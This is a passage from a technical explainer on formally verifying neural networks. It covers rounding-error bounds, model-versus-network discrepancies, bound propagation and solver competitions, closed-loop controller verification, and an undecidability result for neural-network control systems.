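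u/2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = u.

If the model stores the potential in thousandths, the error is never more than 0.001. The real neuron therefore cannot fire if the model's potential always stays more than 0.001 below the threshold. For a neuron that keeps 99% of its potential, the error bound is 0.05.

Rounding error is harder to bound during training because it accumulates in the weights. After 333 presentations, the rounding of the updates alone could shift a weight by 166 units. If weights are stored in thousandths, that is 0.166, almost as much as the starting weights of 0.2 in the XOR model. The shifted weights also affect all later corrections. Without knowing which number format the Kent group used, nobody can calculate an error bound for its XOR verdict.

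### Other differences between the model and the network

The modeller's choices about order, time, inputs and starting weights can each also leave out behaviour that the real network may show. The modeller can usually restore that behaviour, but this adds states to the model.

| Choice in the model | A wider model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons update in a fixed order | Any neuron that has its inputs may move next | More orders to explore |
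| Each calculation takes exactly 5 units | Each takes between 4 and 6 | More possible times and orders |
| The environment rotates four exact patterns | It may choose the pattern and add noise | More branches at each presentation |
| All weights start at one setting | The environment first chooses each weight | Up to 10¹⁸ start states for six weights |

The second row can change a verdict. Suppose the XOR network's input neurons cause no delay. In the forward pass, the output arrives at time 10 if each calculation takes exactly 5 units, and between 8 and 12 if each takes between 4 and 6. The first model therefore always meets a deadline of 11, but the second can miss it, so the property fails there.

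A wider model works like Uppaal's over-approximation. A "for all" verdict also holds for the network if the model includes all of the network's behaviour, but a counterexample may rely on an order or an input that never occurs in practice. A model that is too narrow can produce genuine counterexamples, but its "for all" verdict doesn't cover behaviour the modeller left out.

### When a result for a part does not hold for the whole

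Checking a large network one part at a time can fail, though it would save a great deal of work, because a part may behave differently once it is connected to the rest. In Bowman and Su's example, a pair of competing units loses its clear winner when a second pair feeds back into it. The units, Z and X, inhibit each other with a weight of −1, and each also receives excitation and constant inhibition from outside. The constant inhibition reduces Z's net input by 0.3 and X's by 0.6, so Z wins without the feedback.

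Z and X each excite a different unit of the second pair, component A, with a weight of 6. In the version with feedback, inhibition from A's units replaces the constant inhibition. Each of A's units inhibits whichever of Z or X excites it, with a weight of −3.

The published settings explain why the clear winner disappears. The unit that Z excites has a gain of 3 and a bias of −1, so if z is Z's activation, the unit's own activation heads towards

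1 / (1 + e^(−3(6z − 1))).

For z = 0.5 this is about 0.998, which lowers Z's net input by almost 3, ten times as much as the constant inhibition did. Z therefore suppresses itself whenever it becomes active. When Z's activation falls, the inhibition weakens and the activation can rise again.

With a bias of −10, the unit's activation is only about 0.000006 even at z = 1. Component A is then practically inactive, and the pair has a clear winner again.

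A model checker would have been right to confirm the winner for the isolated pair with constant inhibition, but feedback from A means the inhibition is no longer constant. The contracts of Yao and colleagues state such assumptions explicitly, so that the modeller can check whether the rest of the network satisfies them. In a network with feedback, that check may be as hard as the original problem, because A's output depends on the pair.

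### Checking large trained networks

Other methods can verify far larger networks if training has finished. One of them, bound propagation, calculates limits for each neuron from the limits of its inputs. Suppose the XOR network has all weights at 0.2, and its first input ranges from 0.9 to 1 and its second from 0 to 0.1. The net input of each hidden neuron then lies between 0.18 and 0.22, its activation between about 0.545 and 0.555, and the network's output between about 0.554 and 0.555. This single calculation shows that the output exceeds 0.5 for every one of the infinitely many inputs in this region. A model checker with inputs in thousandths would have to examine 10,201 patterns for the same region and would still miss the values in between.

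The limits can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same input, which is between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but simple limits give −1 to 1 because they ignore that the neurons share an input. Splitting the input range in half narrows the limits to −0.5 and 0.5 for each half. Branch and bound repeats this splitting until the limits are narrow enough or time runs out. Better tools also track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which removes the error in this example without splitting.

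Constraint solvers instead treat the network as a set of equations. Each ReLU neuron's output is either positive or zero, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Checking a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete, and solvers depend on ruling out most combinations without trying them.

The networks in VNN-COMP 2026 range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier with 150,528 input values, although some of its requirements let only one pixel vary. ACAS Xu, a common smaller test, is a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

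Here too, difficulty depends on more than size. In separate tests of six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. For one classifier, that happened on 14% of the problems. The tools can also be wrong. One finalist returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the organizers eventually want to require proofs.

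A typical problem in this competition is to determine whether a trained network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region. It does not cover what happens while the weights change, whether a message arrives before a deadline, or whether the network keeps giving correct answers forever. Communicating automata can express these questions, but they handle large regions of real-valued inputs badly.

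### Networks that control something

Closed-loop verification lies between the two. A network controls a physical system, called the plant, and the plant's new state becomes the network's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 such test problems and four tools for them. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons each controls a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead brakes, and the tool has to show that the distance stays safe for 5 seconds from every starting position and speed in a given range. In another, a network with a single layer of 500 neurons must bring a vehicle to a target within 10 seconds.

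The tools calculate a region that contains every state the system can reach. They describe the plant with differential equations, whereas timed automata could only approximate it. But these models are also inexact. One of the four tools, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, although in the test problems it reacts only at fixed intervals.

The times at which the system is checked also matter. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) verify an encounter between two aircraft, one steered by the ACAS Xu networks and the other flying straight at a constant speed. They criticise an earlier method that examined only separate moments. In their example, the aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and coming within 500 feet of each other counts as a collision. Flying head-on, they get 1,300 feet closer each second,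 so one aircraft can cross the other's 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Checking once per second could therefore miss a collision. To avoid this, Clavière and colleagues calculate a region that includes all the moments in between.

Some methods prove safety with no time limit. Zhou and Tripakis (2024), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start with a condition that holds at the beginning and excludes all unsafe states. If every step from a state that satisfies this condition leads to another that does, the system is always safe. Checking the network and the plant together took more than an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. Zhou and Tripakis instead checked the controller with a network verifier and the plant with a general solver, which took seconds even for two layers of 1,024 neurons.

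The split needs an intermediate condition to connect the two halves, and it fails if that condition allows too much. In one of their examples, a counter s must stay between 0 and 3. The plant resets s to 0 if the network's output is at least 0, and otherwise adds 1. The network outputs −1 for s from 0 to 2 and 1 for s = 3, so the counter is safe. If the intermediate condition requires only that the output be −1 or 1, it allows −1 at s = 3, and the counter appears to reach 4. The condition has to link each state to its output. The lesson is the same as for the competing pair, but here an algorithm finds the missing information by splitting the states into smaller groups. The user still has to supply the starting condition, and the algorithm may never finish, although it did in all of their case studies.

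### A limit that no method can remove

No algorithm can decide reachability for every closed-loop system. Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this for ReLU networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The result holds even when the plant only returns the network's output as its next input and there is a single start state.

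The proof turns a simple kind of program into a network. The program has two counters without an upper limit, and its instructions can add 1, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops. The network's three inputs are the current line p and the two counters, and one pass through the network carries out one instruction. To find out whether the program is at line ℓ, the network calculates

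h = max(0, p − ℓ + 1)

a = max(0, h − 2 × max(0, h − 1)).

For whole numbers, a is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. If line ℓ subtracts 1 from a counter c, the network replaces c with max(0, c − a), which changes c only when the program is at that line. An algorithm that could always decide whether the network reaches the "stop" line could also decide whether the program stops, so no such algorithm exists.

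A three-line program shows what goes wrong in a search. Line 0 adds 1 to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is 0, and line 2 stops. The network's states are

(0, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (1, 2, 0) → …

The program never stops, but the first counter keeps growing, so the search never returns to an earlier state. For some plants, including trivial ones like this, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that finds the target if the system can reach it, but may run forever if it can't.

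This result does not apply to a finite encoding. Its variables are bounded, so it has only finitely many combinations of locations, variable values and zones, and an exhaustive search must end. But the verdict then applies to a different system. With Uppaal's default range, the first counter of the three-line program soon exceeds 32,767, and the verification aborts without a verdict. If the modeller makes the counter stay at its maximum instead, the search ends and correctly reports that the program never stops. The search could give the wrong answer for a program that needs larger numbers before it stops. The encoding also loses the network's exact arithmetic, which alone reversed the verdict on the neuron with threshold 8.

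A digital controller is also finite, so a model with the same number format and rounding could in principle match it exactly. But three 64-bit numbers have 2¹⁹² combinations, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, so the guarantee that the search will end has little practical use.
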